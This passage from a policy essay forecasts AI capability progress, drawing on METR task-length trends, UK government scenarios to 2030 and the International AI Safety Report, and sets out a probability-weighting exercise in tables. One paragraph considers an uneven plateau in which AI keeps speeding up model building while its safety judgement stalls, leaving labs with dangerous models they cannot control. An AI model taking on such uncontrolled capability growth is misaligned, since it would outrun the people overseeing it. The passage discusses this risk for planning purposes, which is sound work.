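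Revenue could keep growing even if capability plateaued. Customers are still learning to use the models they have, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) allows for further gains from better products even if progress slows sharply. Competition is probably the greater danger for the leading companies. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper rivals could catch up, and the leaders would struggle to charge enough to cover their commitments.

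Ge and colleagues point out that predictions of exponential growth already affect people's choices of education and career. A student who gives up on a long degree because they expect AI to do the job by graduation could miss out on a good career if the trend flattens.

Safety plans can also depend on further progress. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If progress stalled everywhere, such a plan would fail, but the systems it was meant to control would not arrive either. An uneven plateau would be worse, because AI might keep getting better at building more capable models, where a computer can often check the results, while its judgement about safety stopped improving. A company that had relied on AI for its safety research would then have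 dangerous models without the research needed to control them.

### The cost of assuming a plateau

People who expect a plateau may prepare too late. Suppose a regulator takes two years to write rules and designs them for today's models. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as long when the rules take effect. Even with a doubling time of eight months, it will be eight times as long.

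Official bodies have already struggled to keep their AI reports current. GO-Science drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. By its own figures, the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned, now has updates between its yearly editions. Bengio and colleagues began publishing them in October 2025 because they found a yearly report too slow.

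Companies can fall behind on their own safeguards too. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July, and Chan and Huamani report that METR also found the company's public risk report understated how fast progress was accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic also appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The delay has probably done little harm so far, because the risk from the July models was low. Close observers also misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

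Preparing for progress that never comes has risks too. Unnecessary rules can delay useful products, and governments don't always repeal them. Still, a government can relax a safeguard more easily than it can build one during an emergency. Rules that take effect when models reach a measured level of capability would reduce the risks of preparing too much or too little, as long as someone measures the models in time.

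### Official scenarios to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues consider four futures plausible and give no probabilities for them. To make the futures concrete, they start from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and METR's seven-month doubling time:

| Scenario | What happens to the doubling time | Software tasks AI can complete half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
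| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | It stays at 7 months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These figures fit the stated doubling times only if a day means 24 hours of work, so 24 days is about 14 working weeks. In the slowing scenario, where each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, task length never reaches a ceiling and grows roughly as time to the power of 2.6.

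Some of these numbers are out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026. By then METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above the level at which progress was supposed to stall until 2030. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March. If that figure doubled every 4 months, AI would have passed the slowing scenario's two days in about September 2026 and would reach the continuing scenario's 24 days around the end of 2027. A plateau is still possible, but it would now be at a much higher level than the paper's.

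Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the accelerating scenario, in which AI matches people at most or all cognitive work by 2030, is also very sensitive to its assumptions. AI would reach that level in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but had little confidence in their predictions.

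*International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the same range of outcomes. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The summary reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2026) describes three plausible outcomes by 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could also continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI begins to speed up AI research.

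This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups worked together. The report's writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues, who interviewed the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* confirms that the report also drew on the OECD scenarios.

GO-Science's June 2026 scenarios cover a narrower range at the slow end, with progress slowing, continuing or taking off but never stopping. GO-Science also lists further gains in capability among its key findings. It doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, because it wants officials to test their policies against all of them. That is sensible, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to spend the most on preparing for.

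### Putting weights on the scenarios

A forecaster can start from the default in which the pace has roughly a 30% chance of changing within a year, divide that 30% among the possible changes, and update after each good measurement. The division in this example is only a guess. It treats any change as happening now, keeps the factor-of-two error and assumes that today's level is known:

| What happens next | Growth in 12 months | Starting weight | Weight if measured growth is 8-fold | Weight if measured growth is 2-fold |
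|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve at its inflection point | 1.8-fold | 5% | 1% | 22% |
| Doubling time rises to 7 months | 3.3-fold | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Doubling time stays at 4 months | 8-fold | 70% | 83% | 42% |
| Doubling time falls to 3 months | 16-fold | 15% | 11% | 1% |

A very disappointing year would more than quadruple the probability the forecaster gives to a plateau, but unchanged growth would still be the most likely single explanation. Someone who began with more doubt about the trend would end up closer to expecting a plateau. Before using the 2-fold figure, the forecaster should check whether developers had paused training or run short of money, because the table covers neither possibility.

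The same probabilities can justify opposite decisions. After the disappointing year, there is still a 43% chance that progress continues at the old pace or faster. That is far too low for an investor who can repay their loans only if growth continues. But a government should still build a $1 billion safeguard if it would prevent $20 billion of damage should progress continue that fast, because the safeguard would be worth its cost at any probability above 5%.
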